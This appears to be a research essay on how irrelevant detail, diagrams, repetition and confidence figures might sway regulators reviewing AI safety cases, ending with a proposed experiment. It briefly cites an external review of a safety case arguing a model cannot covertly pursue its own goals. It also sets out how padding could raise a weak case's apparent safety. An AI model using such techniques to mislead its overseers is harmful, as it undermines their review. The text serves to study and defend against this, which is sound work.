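Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) had already found a different result in judgements about people. They described the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens a judgement that rests on strong evidence. *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015) reports that their participants predicted things like how much electric shock a person would tolerate or how many films the person had seen. Irrelevant facts about the person made the predictions less extreme, and in one task, adding more of these facts made them even less extreme.

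Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, ran a version of this experiment with 160 undergraduates. Some predicted the grade average of a student called Robert, knowing only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned that Robert played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, called himself cheerful, and had never dated anyone for more than two months. At least 80% of a separate group of students had rated each extra fact useless for predicting grades.

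Predictions were 0.575 grade points from the average of 3.0 without the extra facts and 0.315 with them. They moved towards the middle by similar amounts whether the evidence pointed to good grades or bad ones. The extra facts had the same effect when students judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

Half of the students expected to explain their impressions in a taped interview afterwards. Their predictions fell from 0.62 points away from the average to 0.11. Their written notes suggest that expecting an interview led them to use more of the information without making them better at judging which parts were useful. One student decided that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, and another that his cheerfulness meant he was superficial. These students also responded more strongly to extra evidence that was relevant.

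One of several explanations of dilution, proposed by Nisbett and colleagues, is that people judge by resemblance. Someone who studies three hours a week closely resembles the stereotype of a failing student, and adding that they keep house plants weakens the resemblance. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found support for a version of this idea in which irrelevant facts that are typical of the stereotype can leave the judgement unchanged or even strengthen it.

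Another explanation is that readers assume whatever they are given is relevant, as it usually is in conversation. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* reports an experiment with product information and argues that this assumption partly explains dilution. The assumption is reasonable for a safety case, because the developer chose what to include, and a reviewer without technical training has no obvious way to tell that a paragraph on learning rates is irrelevant.

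### A reader who averages

A third explanation is that people average pieces of evidence when they should combine them. Suppose the company tests its coding assistant on projects with symbolic links and finds that it sometimes overwrites files outside the project. On this finding alone, a reviewer puts the probability that the assistant is safe at 10%. The safety case then adds four neutral details: the number of subnetworks, the method for splitting text, the learning rate and the location of the data centre.

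For each new item, a Bayesian reader multiplies the odds that the assistant is safe by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the item if the assistant is safe divided by the probability of seeing it if the assistant is unsafe. An irrelevant item is equally likely in both cases, so its ratio is 1. The odds stay at 1 to 9, and the probability that the assistant is safe stays at 10%.

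An averaging reader gives the bad finding a score of 0.1 and each neutral item a score of 0.5:

(0.1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.42.

The probability of safety has risen from 10% to 42%, although nothing in the four paragraphs bears on safety. If the tests had gone well and put the probability at 90%, the same four items would lower it:

(0.9 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.58.

Padding therefore helps a weak case and harms a strong one. Even genuine evidence can harm a case if it is weak. Someone who averages a favourable finding that scores 0.9 with a second that scores 0.6 will drop to 0.75. A Bayesian who started from even odds and treated the findings as independent would rise to about 0.93.

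Whether padding changes a decision depends on the regulator's threshold. Neutral items with a score of 0.5 can never raise a bad case above 50%, so a regulator who approves only systems that seem at least 80% likely to be safe will reject the bad case with or without padding. But that regulator would also reject the padded good case. The padded bad case passes if the burden of proof is on the regulator instead, for example if the regulator can block a release only when the probability of safety appears to be below 30%.

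The result also depends on the neutral score. A reviewer who believes that most submissions are sound might score an uninformative paragraph at 0.8. The bad case then rises to 66%, and the good case falls only to 82%.

Real readers don't follow this rule exactly. In *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2015) could account for people's judgements of faces with a model that mixes averaging and optimal combination. The example above uses averaging alone, so its numbers illustrate the direction of the effect better than its size.

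*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* challenges the usual interpretation. Participants estimated likelihood ratios for simple visual evidence, so the researchers could compare each judgement with the correct value. People judged the mixed evidence about right but overrated the strong evidence when they saw it alone. If reviewers do the same, the 90% in the example was too high to begin with, and the padding makes their judgement more accurate by accident. Reviewers may not treat test results as people treat simple images, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a shorter document always leads to a better verdict.

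### Auditors

Auditors are a better comparison for safety reviewers than undergraduates are, because auditors also assess documents from a company that wants a favourable verdict. Hackenbrack (1992), in *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*, asked auditors how much a client's risk of fraud had changed. According to Perry, they estimated a smaller change when the file mixed irrelevant material with the relevant facts.

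Later experiments, which Perry also reviews, found dilution in other audit tasks but did not replicate the earlier result on accountability. Hoffman and Patton (1997) told some auditors that they might have to defend their answers to a panel of experienced colleagues. These auditors showed no more dilution than the others, but they gave higher estimates of fraud risk overall. Glover (1997) also found that accountability had no effect on dilution. Perhaps professionals who expect questions become cautious in the direction their job rewards, while students, who have no such job, look for meaning in every detail. The student experiments had only ten people per condition, so the results from professionals deserve more weight here.

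Glover also found that time pressure reduced dilution, apparently because auditors in a hurry concentrated on the relevant facts. To do this, they have to know which facts are relevant. Shelton's 1999 experiment, *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence*, is consistent with this. Irrelevant evidence diluted the judgements of audit seniors, who are fairly junior despite the title, about whether a company could stay in business, but it didn't dilute those of managers and partners. An official who has reviewed industrial safety cases for twenty years but knows little about AI has only part of a partner's experience, and the audit studies can't show which part prevents dilution.

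In Perry's own experiment, with 149 auditors and other accounting professionals, irrelevant client information had a diluting effect in both directions, lowering ratings of high-risk cases and raising ratings of low-risk ones. Each participant rated the cases before and after seeing this information. Extreme first ratings tend to move towards the middle on a second attempt anyway, so the added information may not have caused all of the change. Tetlock and Boettger's experiment with students avoids this problem because different people saw the short and long descriptions.

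These results are hard to reconcile with trust junk if irrelevant detail always counts as neutral. In the bar exam experiment, the average rating for racial fairness rose from 3.9 to 4.8 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, and agreement with the model moved further from 50%. Averaging in neutral items would have pulled both towards the middle. Participants must have treated at least some of the additions as points in the model's favour, and the 93.7% accuracy score is a plausible example. Peters and Rothbart's finding suggests how both results could hold. Technical detail may strengthen a favourable impression if it seems typical of a careful developer, and dilute it if it seems typical of nothing in particular.

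If irrelevant detail makes a strong safety case less convincing, an honest company should cut it, but if the detail impresses regulators, leaving it out puts the company at a disadvantage to competitors that include it. Correll and colleagues tested only an unfair model, so their experiment can't show how the same detail would affect judgements of a fair one.

### Information capture

Dilution happens to someone who has read the irrelevant material. With a very large submission, the reviewer may not get through the relevant part.

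Wagner called a version of this problem "information capture" in a 2010 *Duke Law Journal* article. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes it as regulated parties using the volume and technical complexity of information to gain control over an agency's decisions. Parties with more resources can submit more, which gives them an advantage. An American agency must consider public comments before it issues a final rule, so it can't ignore the longest ones.

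Suppose a reviewer has 60 hours to evaluate a safety case and needs six minutes to read each page. A 200-page case takes 20 hours to read, which leaves 40 for rerunning tests and looking for defeaters. A 600-page case takes all 60 hours and leaves no time for either, even if it contains exactly the same evidence and the reviewer is immune to dilution.

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in American AI policy. They gathered comments on 40 proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After removing very short comments, duplicates and unreadable files, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter.

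Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture, in which companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made over half of all self-citations, and those 38 included civil society organisations and universities as well as companies.

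That conclusion holds for citations, but Wagner was concerned about volume, which is lost when comments are compared at equal length. A company that files 200 pages with few references scores low on this measure but still takes up days of an official's time. The researchers also discarded every attachment after the first, mostly duplicates and supplementary material such as research papers. Only 165 submissions had several attachments, so this probably changed little overall, but it removed material from the submissions that had the most. Counting citations also misses unsourced technical claims, which can be harder to check than sourced ones.

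The study did not measure how the comments affected the agencies' decisions, and other research on that question is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yackee and others finding that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a long submission in detail to protect itself in court and then do what it had planned.

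Safety cases are harder for reviewers to check than comments on a proposed rule. People with opposed interests comment on the same rule, so a university can point out what a company has omitted. A safety case usually comes from one company, which also holds the test logs, and the reviewer has no rival submission to compare it with. Much of what commenters cite is public, but only the developer can give a reviewer the access needed to check a claim about an unreleased model.

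A safety case reviewer also has to reach a verdict on the document, whereas an agency can finish a rule without settling whether any particular comment was right. If the safety case is too long to check, the reviewer must either reject it without finding a fault or accept it without finishing the check. A regulator with the authority to return the case unread and ask for a shorter one would have a third choice. An agency that must consider every comment does not have that choice.

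## How emphasis, diagrams and numbers affect safety case review

Researchers don't appear to have run experiments on how presentation affects safety case review in the older industries either. The evidence from safety engineering consists of close readings of real cases, guidance from people who work with them, interviews, and studies of accidents. Most of it comes from trained engineers, and it is better evidence of the flaws in safety cases than of how presentation affects a reviewer's verdict.

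### Two reviewers, three safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined how common faulty reasoning is in published safety cases. Two of them independently read three industrial cases and marked each step that looked fallacious. They chose these cases partly because people without expert knowledge of the industry could follow them, so the two readers were roughly in the position of a non-specialist reviewer, although both knew some logic. They judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe.

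The first case supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically. The reviewers read its nine pages of diagrams. Reviewer A found 15 fallacies and reviewer B found 18, but their combined list had 29 entries, so they had only four in common (15 + 18 − 29).

One inference accounts for much of the difference between A's and B's totals. The case repeated it many times, and B marked it every time, while A marked it a few times and then ignored it. The two agreed no better than the totals imply. If the repeated inference is counted once, A found 12 separate problems and B found four, and that inference was the only one they shared. Each also complained twice about ambiguous wording, but never about the same passage.

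The study was not designed to measure agreement, and two readers are too few to measure it well. A had more experience with logic, which may explain why A found a greater variety of problems. Still, a developer who sent this case to B alone would have learned of four of its 15 separate problems.

In the second case, a Swiss plan to store radioactive waste in a clay formation, A found three fallacies and B found none. They later agreed that one of the three was sound reasoning. In the third case, a preliminary study for a safety case covering all European airspace, A found ten fallacies and B found eight, again with four in common.

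Irrelevant support was the most common problem overall. For example, the developer in the first case claimed to have sufficient direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid, and placed four premises under the claim. Only one was relevant. The other three stated that the programme specified various aspects of the training, but a programme can specify all of these and still teach pilots the wrong things. These three premises are padding in the sense used earlier, but the diagram shows them as support.

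Both reviewers found the waste case, the only one they read as prose, the most convincing of the three. This is weak evidence about the effect of prose versus diagrams, because different teams wrote the cases about different systems and the two airspace cases were preliminary. A diagram may also have made flaws easier to find. The reviewers had no list of known flaws to check their findings against, so a short list of fallacies could mean either that the argument was sound or that they missed its faults.

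### Fallacies of presentation

Greenwell and colleagues combined five general lists of fallacies into one list of 33 for safety arguments, to help other reviewers. Four entries at least partly concern presentation.

Two of them, the irrelevant premise and the verbose argument, are diversionary arguments, which contain so much irrelevant material that a reader may overlook a weakly supported claim. In the case for the coding assistant, an irrelevant premise would be the number of subnetworks, offered as a reason to believe that the assistant leaves outside files alone. A verbose argument might draw no conclusion from that number but describe the architecture at such length that the reader forgets to ask about symbolic links.

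Pseudo-precision usually means giving a figure more exactly than the data allow. At 95% confidence, the coding assistant's test log is consistent with any rate of safe sessions from 99.995% to 100%. If the company writes that the assistant is "99.9988% safe", it has no basis for the last digits, but a reader may well take them as a sign of careful measurement.

The fourth entry, the vacuous explanation, is close to the circular explanations that Cruz and Lombrozo tested. "Policy-conditioned action selection" would be an example of a vacuous explanation. Greenwell and colleagues class vacuous explanations as linguistic fallacies, in which misleading language leads the reader to a conclusion that the argument does not support.

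They left out "style over substance", the mistake of judging an argument by its presentation. They classed it as an emotional appeal, alongside scare tactics, and assumed that safety arguments contain neither emotional appeals nor deliberate deception. They also left out "misleading accent", where stressing part of a true statement suggests something false.

This was an assumption, not a finding from the three cases. It also seems too generous, because a clean layout can win over a reader without stirring emotion or being intended to mislead. A better reason to keep "style over substance" off a list like this one is that reviewers use the list to mark faulty steps in a document. When good presentation sways a reader, the reader makes the error, and the document may contain no faulty step to mark. A reviewer could therefore check a case against all 33 entries, find nothing, and still have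 been swayed by its appearance.

### How to read a GSN diagram

The diagrams in the airspace cases used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a format that links safety claims to the arguments and evidence that support them. Researchers at the University of York began developing it in the early 1990s. The rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018), written by a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers.

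A GSN diagram puts the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The smallest useful version of the coding assistant's case has three boxes:

| Box | Shape | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Rectangle | The assistant changes an outside file in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions |
| Goal 2 | Rectangle | The assistant changed no outside file in 60,000 test sessions |
| Solution 1 | Circle | Test session log |

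In GSN, a "goal" is a claim, a "solution" is a reference to evidence, and an arrow with a solid head means "is supported by". One such arrow runs from Goal 1 to Goal 2 and represents the claim that Goal 2, if true, is enough to establish Goal 1. Another runs from Goal 2 to Solution 1 and represents the claim that the log is enough to establish that no outside file changed during testing.

This safety case fails at the first arrow, which depends on the test sessions resembling customers' sessions. The missing symbolic links mean they don't. But the arrow has no text, so a reader who checks the three boxes will find that the log exists and that the count of 60,000 is correct, and may not notice that the arrow is the weakest part of the argument.

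GSN has symbols that can show this gap. The author can add a parallelogram, which describes the reasoning between two levels of claims, or an oval marked with an A, which states an assumption. An oval containing "test sessions resemble customers' sessions" would prompt reviewers to ask whether that is true. A hollow diamond under a claim means the author has not yet argued for it. These symbols help only if the author notices the gap and chooses to show it.

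SCSC notes that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true, and it lists common mistakes. In one example, an industrial press is claimed to be safe to operate because a safety cage surrounds its drive belts, but the diagram leaves out the step that would connect the cage to any hazard. In another, the statement that a system has no common-mode failures (single causes that disable several parts at once) is marked as context, the symbol for background information, when it should have been marked as an assumption. A reader who knows the symbols might reasonably skip a context box, even though this one contains a substantial, unsupported claim about safety.

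A diagram can also make a minor matter look as important as a major one. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) includes part of an invented safety case for an insulin pump. One box in the diagram contains the claim that any doubts about the word processor used for the design documents are acceptable. The claim may be worth recording, but its box looks much like the others. In prose, an author would probably mention the word processor only briefly.

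### When reviewers comment on the wording

According to the 2018 standard, people who regularly review safety cases say a key difficulty is finding the argument. They have to do "industrial archaeology" to uncover the claims and evidence. This can lead to repeated rounds of comments that mostly concern presentation rather than the argument's structure and content. The standard takes its staged review method from a 2007 paper by Tim Kelly, who did much of the early work on GSN.

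In the experiments on jargon, readers thought better of an explanation because of its wording. Here, reviewers see that the document is poor and say so, but they spend their effort on improving it. Suppose a reviewer returns the coding assistant's case with 40 comments on undefined acronyms and missing cross-references. The company fixes all 40, and the second draft is much easier to read. Both sides can point to a demanding review, but nobody has yet asked about symbolic links. The reviewer may also feel that the company has earned an approval by answering every comment.

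Unclear presentation could also hurt the developer by leading a reviewer to reject a sound case. SCSC notes that an argument may appear weak only because the author hasn't expressed it clearly, and advises reviewers to settle questions of expression before they criticise the reasoning.

The warning rests on reviewers' experience, and nobody seems to have counted their comments to see whether a larger share concern presentation when a case is obscure. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) offers some support. It reports interviews with 19 people who had experience of real cases, all of whom had used some form of independent or peer review to gain confidence in a case. Only five described checking step by step whether an argument's premises supported each conclusion, and they usually contrasted this with reviews that check spelling, notation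 or style. Superficial review evidently happens, but the interviews don't establish that badly written documents cause it. Lack of time would explain it equally well, and one participant said that asking people to examine every step of a large diagram becomes labour-intensive.

### Diagrams, prose, tables and logic

Supporters of GSN say that it helps people understand a safety case. SCSC expects this to improve debate between developers and assessors and help them agree sooner. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* similarly says that diagrams make a safety case easier to check by making its reasoning explicit. Both claims are plausible, and because they concern readers' performance, an experiment could test them by giving one group a diagram and another group the same argument in prose.

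The interviews come closest to evidence on this point, but they record opinions. Of the 19 practitioners, 17 had used structured notations such as GSN, 13 had used prose, and 11 had used both. Many liked structured notations. One had worked with hundreds of pages of safety documents and found that a structured case connected each piece of evidence to the argument. Four criticized the notations, including one who complained that they add "all kinds of stuff" that is unnecessary, when arguments are about premises and reasoning.

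Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, and most had written safety cases as well as reviewed them. An author may learn a lot by organising evidence into a diagram, but an official seeing the finished diagram for the first time won't necessarily understand it better than a page of prose.

In *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, Heavner and Holloway (2017) were concerned that people who have never seen Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) must learn what each symbol means and where to start before they get to the argument, and that some won't make the effort. Law and philosophy, which have at least as much experience with complicated arguments, rely almost entirely on prose. Heavner and Holloway propose two alternatives, a structured essay and a table, but don't say that either is better than a diagram.

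Psychological research on learning from text has found that people who know little about a subject learn best when the text spells out every step, while people who know more can learn better when they have to fill in some steps themselves. Heavner and Holloway therefore recommend the essay for newcomers and suggest that the table, which can leave steps unstated, may suit experienced assessors.

The first recommendation seems sensible. The second is riskier, because those studies measured how well people learned from a text, while an assessor has to find the flaws in one. Supplying a missing step shows that a student has understood the lesson, but an assessor who does the same may approve an argument that the developer never made. Readers may also fill gaps this way when they meet jargon. An expert would at least fill the gap with something true of most systems, but it might be false of the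 one under review.

#### Formal logic

Some researchers propose writing safety arguments in symbols so that software can check them. This might reduce presentation effects, because the quality of the prose wouldn't affect the software's result. *Formal Assurance Arguments*, by Graydon, surveyed 20 papers with proposals of this kind. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion, but none of the 20 had substantial evidence of a benefit.

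Graydon mainly objects that software checks only the form of an argument. In one example, a program starts from three statements: the Desert Bank is a bank, banks are next to rivers, and any bank is next to whatever banks are next to. It then proves that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid, but the conclusion is false because "bank" has two meanings, which a person sees at once.

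He also revisited the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found in real safety cases. They fall into seven kinds, none of which is strictly an error of logical form. Software can't detect that a specification of a training programme is poor evidence that the training works, because that depends on what the words mean. If an author wrote this weak inference into the system as a rule, the software would apply it.

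Symbols can also affect how people read a safety case. Graydon notes that their names mean nothing to a machine but can mislead people. For example, a developer might define a symbol called `files_protected` that is true whenever the assistant has passed its tests. The proof would be correct, but an official who read only its last line would conclude that the files are protected, when the proof shows only that the assistant passed its tests. Most officials would probably read only the last line, because following formal logic takes training. Brunel and Cazin, who advocate one such formal system, acknowledged that "pretty" presentation should be a major concern, because the aim is to convince a certification authority and not a specialist in logic.

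The choice of format rests mainly on opinion and research into other kinds of reading. Graydon proposes measuring how quickly and how well people with different backgrounds understand formal and informal versions of an argument. The same design would work for diagrams and tables.

### Emphasis and repetition

An author can change the emphasis of a safety case without changing any facts, for example by moving the description of the test projects to the first page. Repetition also adds emphasis, and Heavner and Holloway advise against it. They recommend stating each assumption or piece of background once, at the highest level of the argument where it applies. They warn that repeated information may give an assessor more confidence in the argument than the system justifies.

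The averaging reader described earlier illustrates how this could happen. Suppose the case contains one favourable finding, with a score of 0.9, and one unfavourable finding, with a score of 0.1. The average is 0.5. If the company mentions the favourable finding twice more and the reader counts each mention as a new item, the average becomes

(3 × 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.7.

A Bayesian reader who is 50% confident in a claim would stay at 50% after a second mention of the same test, because the repetition contains no new evidence. Reviewers presumably notice some repetition and discount it, but repetition is harder to notice when the same test appears as a bar chart on one page, a percentage on another, and a line in the summary. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) may help, since it allows several claims to be linked to the same item of evidence.

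The order of statements could also matter. Heavner and Holloway give the example of an author who concludes that at least four in five students in a room are male, on the evidence that half of all people are. The reader will object, but is more likely to accept the conclusion if the author says at the start that the room is in a boys' school. Heavner and Holloway recommend stating such assumptions early, which is good practice when the assumptions are true. The company could use the same technique by stating on page one that its test projects are representative when they are not. Every later figure would then seem more persuasive, and the reader would have read the false assumption many pages earlier.

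No experiment appears to have varied emphasis, repetition or order in a safety case. Heavner and Holloway's advice draws on studies of other readers, which makes it a reasonable precaution, but how much these features affect a trained assessor is unknown.

### Confidence numbers

Several methods assign a number to each part of a safety case and combine the numbers into a single figure for confidence in the main claim. Diemert and colleagues asked 19 practitioners about these methods. Thirteen had a negative opinion and one had a positive opinion. Only two had used such a method on a real system.

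Some people who have watched others read safety cases objected that a baseless number is worse than none. They predicted that a manager or regulator who knows little about safety cases might trust the number, because people rightly trust numbers in other areas of engineering. Without it, the manager or regulator would have to find another way to judge the case.

A single figure can also hide how many judgements went into it. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial safety case with about 500 elements and a Bayesian method that needs two numerical inputs for each, or roughly 1,000 in total. If the method returns 0.82, a reviewer can't tell from that figure which inputs came from test data and which an analyst guessed. Ten participants said such results are difficult to interpret. It is unclear, for example, whether 0.82 is high enough to deploy a system, or what an increase to 0.87 after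 more work would mean.

The methods themselves are also in doubt. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples in several publications and either had little success or got implausible results.

Using numbers can still help reviewers find errors that verbal ratings hide. A reviewer who writes a percentage beside each step can multiply them to see how doubt compounds, which isn't possible if every step is marked "high confidence". The only interviewee who supported using numbers had found it useful to give experts an initial figure, even an arbitrary one, and ask them to correct it. This may well draw out opinions that an open question would not, but people's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they see.

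Reviewers probably need to see the inputs to a confidence figure. If a company reports 95% confidence and shows that this depends on a guess that the tests were 99% likely to be representative, a reviewer can challenge the guess without understanding the method. Without the inputs, she can only trust or reject the figure. Nobody seems to have tested whether such figures change reviewers' decisions, or whether showing the inputs helps.

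### Safety cases that looked complete

The Nimrod review's warning about paperwork exercises came out of an accident, and accidents also prompted the work of Greenwell and colleagues. In one case they had studied, the failure of a system meant to warn when aircraft fly too low contributed to a major airline crash. The accidents they studied led them to suspect that safety arguments sometimes rely on faulty reasoning.

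An inquiry is good at establishing what was in a document, who received it and what they did next. For example, it can find that a hazard log had gaps or that nobody checked the evidence behind a claim.

An inquiry will find it much harder to show that the document's appearance caused the decision. The officials saw only one version of the case, and nobody can test how they would have judged a plainer one at the time. Investigators also know which paragraph turned out to matter, so its position on the page looks like a serious fault to them, though the original readers had no reason to single it out from hundreds of others.

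Inquiries also have a selection problem because they follow failures. Suppose 90% of all safety cases look complete and looking complete has no effect on the quality of the review. About 90% of failed systems will then have had a complete-looking safety case. An investigator who reads only the cases for failed systems could easily mistake this pattern for a cause. To learn whether appearance matters, the investigator would also have to read the cases for systems that did not fail.

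Even an accident doesn't prove that a safety case was wrong. Greenwell and colleagues distinguish between an event assessed in the safety case as very unlikely and an event left out of it. The first can happen, though rarely, when the safety case is sound, so only the second shows that the case must have been defective.

One practitioner interviewed by Diemert and colleagues described problems that came to light without an accident. The practitioner's organisation had produced a safety case for each release of its product. When the team first looked systematically for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about 12 of which were not easy to fix. Presumably the earlier safety cases had seemed adequate to the people who wrote them. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns the writers more than any outside reviewer, but it shows that a team can miss problems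 through several safety cases in a row despite having every incentive to find them.

### Documents that AI writes

A language model can produce a fluent, well-organised safety case in minutes. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) draws on the principles of British nuclear regulation to argue that safety cases were originally meant to show that people understood the risks well enough to accept responsibility for them. He argues that a case written by software could be coherent and complete even if nobody at the company has that understanding.

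Reviewers may not notice, because they can also overestimate their own understanding. Bloomfield cites the illusion of explanatory depth, a finding that people think they understand how complex things work until they have to explain them step by step. An official who reads a clear account of the coding assistant's safeguards may think she understands them until a colleague asks what happens when the assistant follows a symbolic link.

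He also draws on a study of novice programmers for the idea of "epistemic debt", which builds up when people use AI to produce working software faster than they come to understand it. The analogy with safety cases is plausible but loose, because a programmer discovers the debt when the program eventually needs repair, while a company may never have to defend a given paragraph of its safety case unless a reviewer asks about it.

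Bloomfield worked on a tool that assembles safety cases from formal theories, using logic rather than a language model. He hopes it will reduce errors and remove needless variation between documents. Reviewers could then concentrate on whether the underlying theories are sound. But he also lists several risks. Understanding a theory might take as much work as reviewing the case it produced. Reviewers who receive a finished argument might no longer have the discussions in which they used to discover problems. If a language model is used, it may generate plausible but wrong arguments whose errors are hard to detect.

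People wrote coherent documents that nobody properly understood long before language models existed. There are reasons to expect AI to make this problem worse. Reviewers can often find gaps in an author's knowledge by looking for confused paragraphs, but a language model can make those paragraphs read as smoothly as the rest. On the other hand, a company could use the same model to look for missing steps in its own argument.

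Nobody has tested Bloomfield's argument on reviewers of safety cases. He describes the work as preliminary and leaves trials for later. The tests he suggests include giving reviewers automated arguments that are plausible but logically flawed, and taking away the automated assistance to see whether reviewers can still defend the judgement they made with it.

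## How to measure the effect on reviewers

An experiment could measure the effect of presentation by giving reviewers plausible but flawed arguments, as Bloomfield suggests, and giving a comparison group the same arguments in plainer documents. No published experiment appears to have done this with regulators or other officials.

### Whom researchers have tested

Most participants in studies that varied presentation have been students, paid online volunteers or auditors. The nearest experiment with officials, which the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences describes in *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, concerned public spending, not AI. In 2021, 192 federal employees from 22 agencies stated the most they would pay for hypothetical government programmes. When a programme's impact doubled, they valued it only 33% more (90% confidence interval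 21% to 45%).

The researchers also tested two presentation aids, one that put two programmes side by side and one that converted the total cost into an annual cost per person affected. Toma and Bell's *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* reports that these aids raised the 33% to about 53%. Members of the public started lower, at 21%, and rose by a similar amount. So presentation can change officials' judgements, in this case for the better. But naming a price for an imaginary programme is very different from approving a real AI system. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* adds that officials who knew the programme's subject area responded more to its impact, while those who reported experience with evaluation did not.

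*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) varied the evidence itself in a conjoint experiment, in which people judge options that differ in several features at once. The size of a programme's effect and its fit with local conditions influenced policymakers' recommendations most, while the evaluation method, sample size and statistical significance had little impact. If officials read safety cases the same way, they might give a log of 600 test sessions with no failures nearly as much weight as one of 60,000, even though the shorter log can only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 200. Padding can't much worsen the judgement of a reviewer who already ignores the quality of the evidence, so an experiment has to measure how well reviewers judge plain documents.

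Regulators have taken part in research on their own judgement. In *Risk Perception of Prescription Drugs* (Beyer, Fasolo and colleagues, 2013), 75 medical assessors from nine EU countries rated the risks and benefits of 28 drugs. A related paper, *Risk attitudes and personality traits predict perceptions of benefits and risks*, compared assessors' ratings with their personalities. Neither study varied how the information about a drug looked.

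Experiments that use AI documents have tested people with technical knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings, including a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that avoided catastrophic risk. The readings made different arguments, so a difference in response could come from the arguments rather than the presentation. *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems* (2020) asked people who had built AI models to rate the quality of existing documentation, but did not ask them to decide whether a system was safe.

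### Writing the test cases

An experiment could use eight short safety cases, each about a different AI system. The experimenter would write each case in four versions: sound and plain, sound and padded, flawed and plain, and flawed and padded. The flaw should change as little of the text as possible. In the coding assistant's case, every version could state that a third of customers' sessions involve projects with symbolic links. A table would show that a third of the test sessions did too in the sound versions, and that none did in the flawed versions. The flaw would change nothing else, including the 60,000 clean sessions, and a reviewer could find it only by comparing the table with the description of customers.

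Emerson and colleagues gave peer reviewers at medical journals one of two fabricated papers with identical methods sections, one reporting a positive result and the other no effect. Reviewers found more errors in the no-effect paper and scored the methods higher in the positive one. The papers differed in their reported result, so this was not a presentation effect as defined here, but the same kind of comparison would work for measuring the effect of padding.

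The experimenter would randomly assign each reviewer to plain or padded documents. Every reviewer would judge the safety cases for all eight systems, four sound and four flawed, without being told how many had flaws. The experimenter would vary which four were flawed between reviewers, so that an unusually persuasive case didn't always appear in its sound version. The kind of flaw should vary too. One case might rest on tests of an earlier model, and another might contain an arithmetic error.

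Each case also has to state the decision at stake and what harm would be unacceptable. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The argument did not define severe harm, so they adopted their own definition of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. If 80 reviewers each used their own definition, some would agree about the evidence but reach different verdicts. Random assignment would stop these differences from favouring either group on average, but they would still make any effect of padding harder to detect.

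#### Checking that the padding is irrelevant

At least three specialists who did not write the cases should check the padding. They would read the claim and the plain case, then consider each added paragraph separately and say whether it makes the claim more likely to be true, less likely or neither. The experimenter would rewrite or remove any paragraph that even one specialist said changed that likelihood, and have the specialists check the new version. Judging paragraphs one at a time should help, because the appearance of the whole document might sway the specialists too. The specialists should also confirm that each seeded flaw undermines its claim and that the sound cases have no serious flaws.

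*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) used a similar check in an experiment on AI models that judge whether other AI systems behaved safely. Three annotators compared each rewritten version of the judges' instructions with the original on six dimensions. In one test, rewrites the annotators had certified as equivalent still produced extra changes of verdict, from 0.5% for one model to 6.1% for another. AI judges are no substitute for officials, but the experiment shows that certifying two texts as equivalent does not establish that readers will treat them as equivalent.

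Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make this separation precise for explanations of AI predictions. Their ideal decision-maker is like the flawless reader described earlier, and makes the best use of every piece of information. Let R(E) be this decision-maker's expected score with the evidence E, and R(E, D) the expected score after also reading the detail D. The value of the detail is

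R(E, D) − R(E).

For irrelevant detail the value is zero, whatever effect it has on real reviewers.

Specialists should judge how much a paragraph changes the probability that the assistant is safe, not whether it changes the decision. Suppose a paragraph raises that probability from 90% to 91%, and the regulator approves anything above 80%. An ideal decision-maker would have approved without the paragraph, but it is still weak evidence rather than padding.

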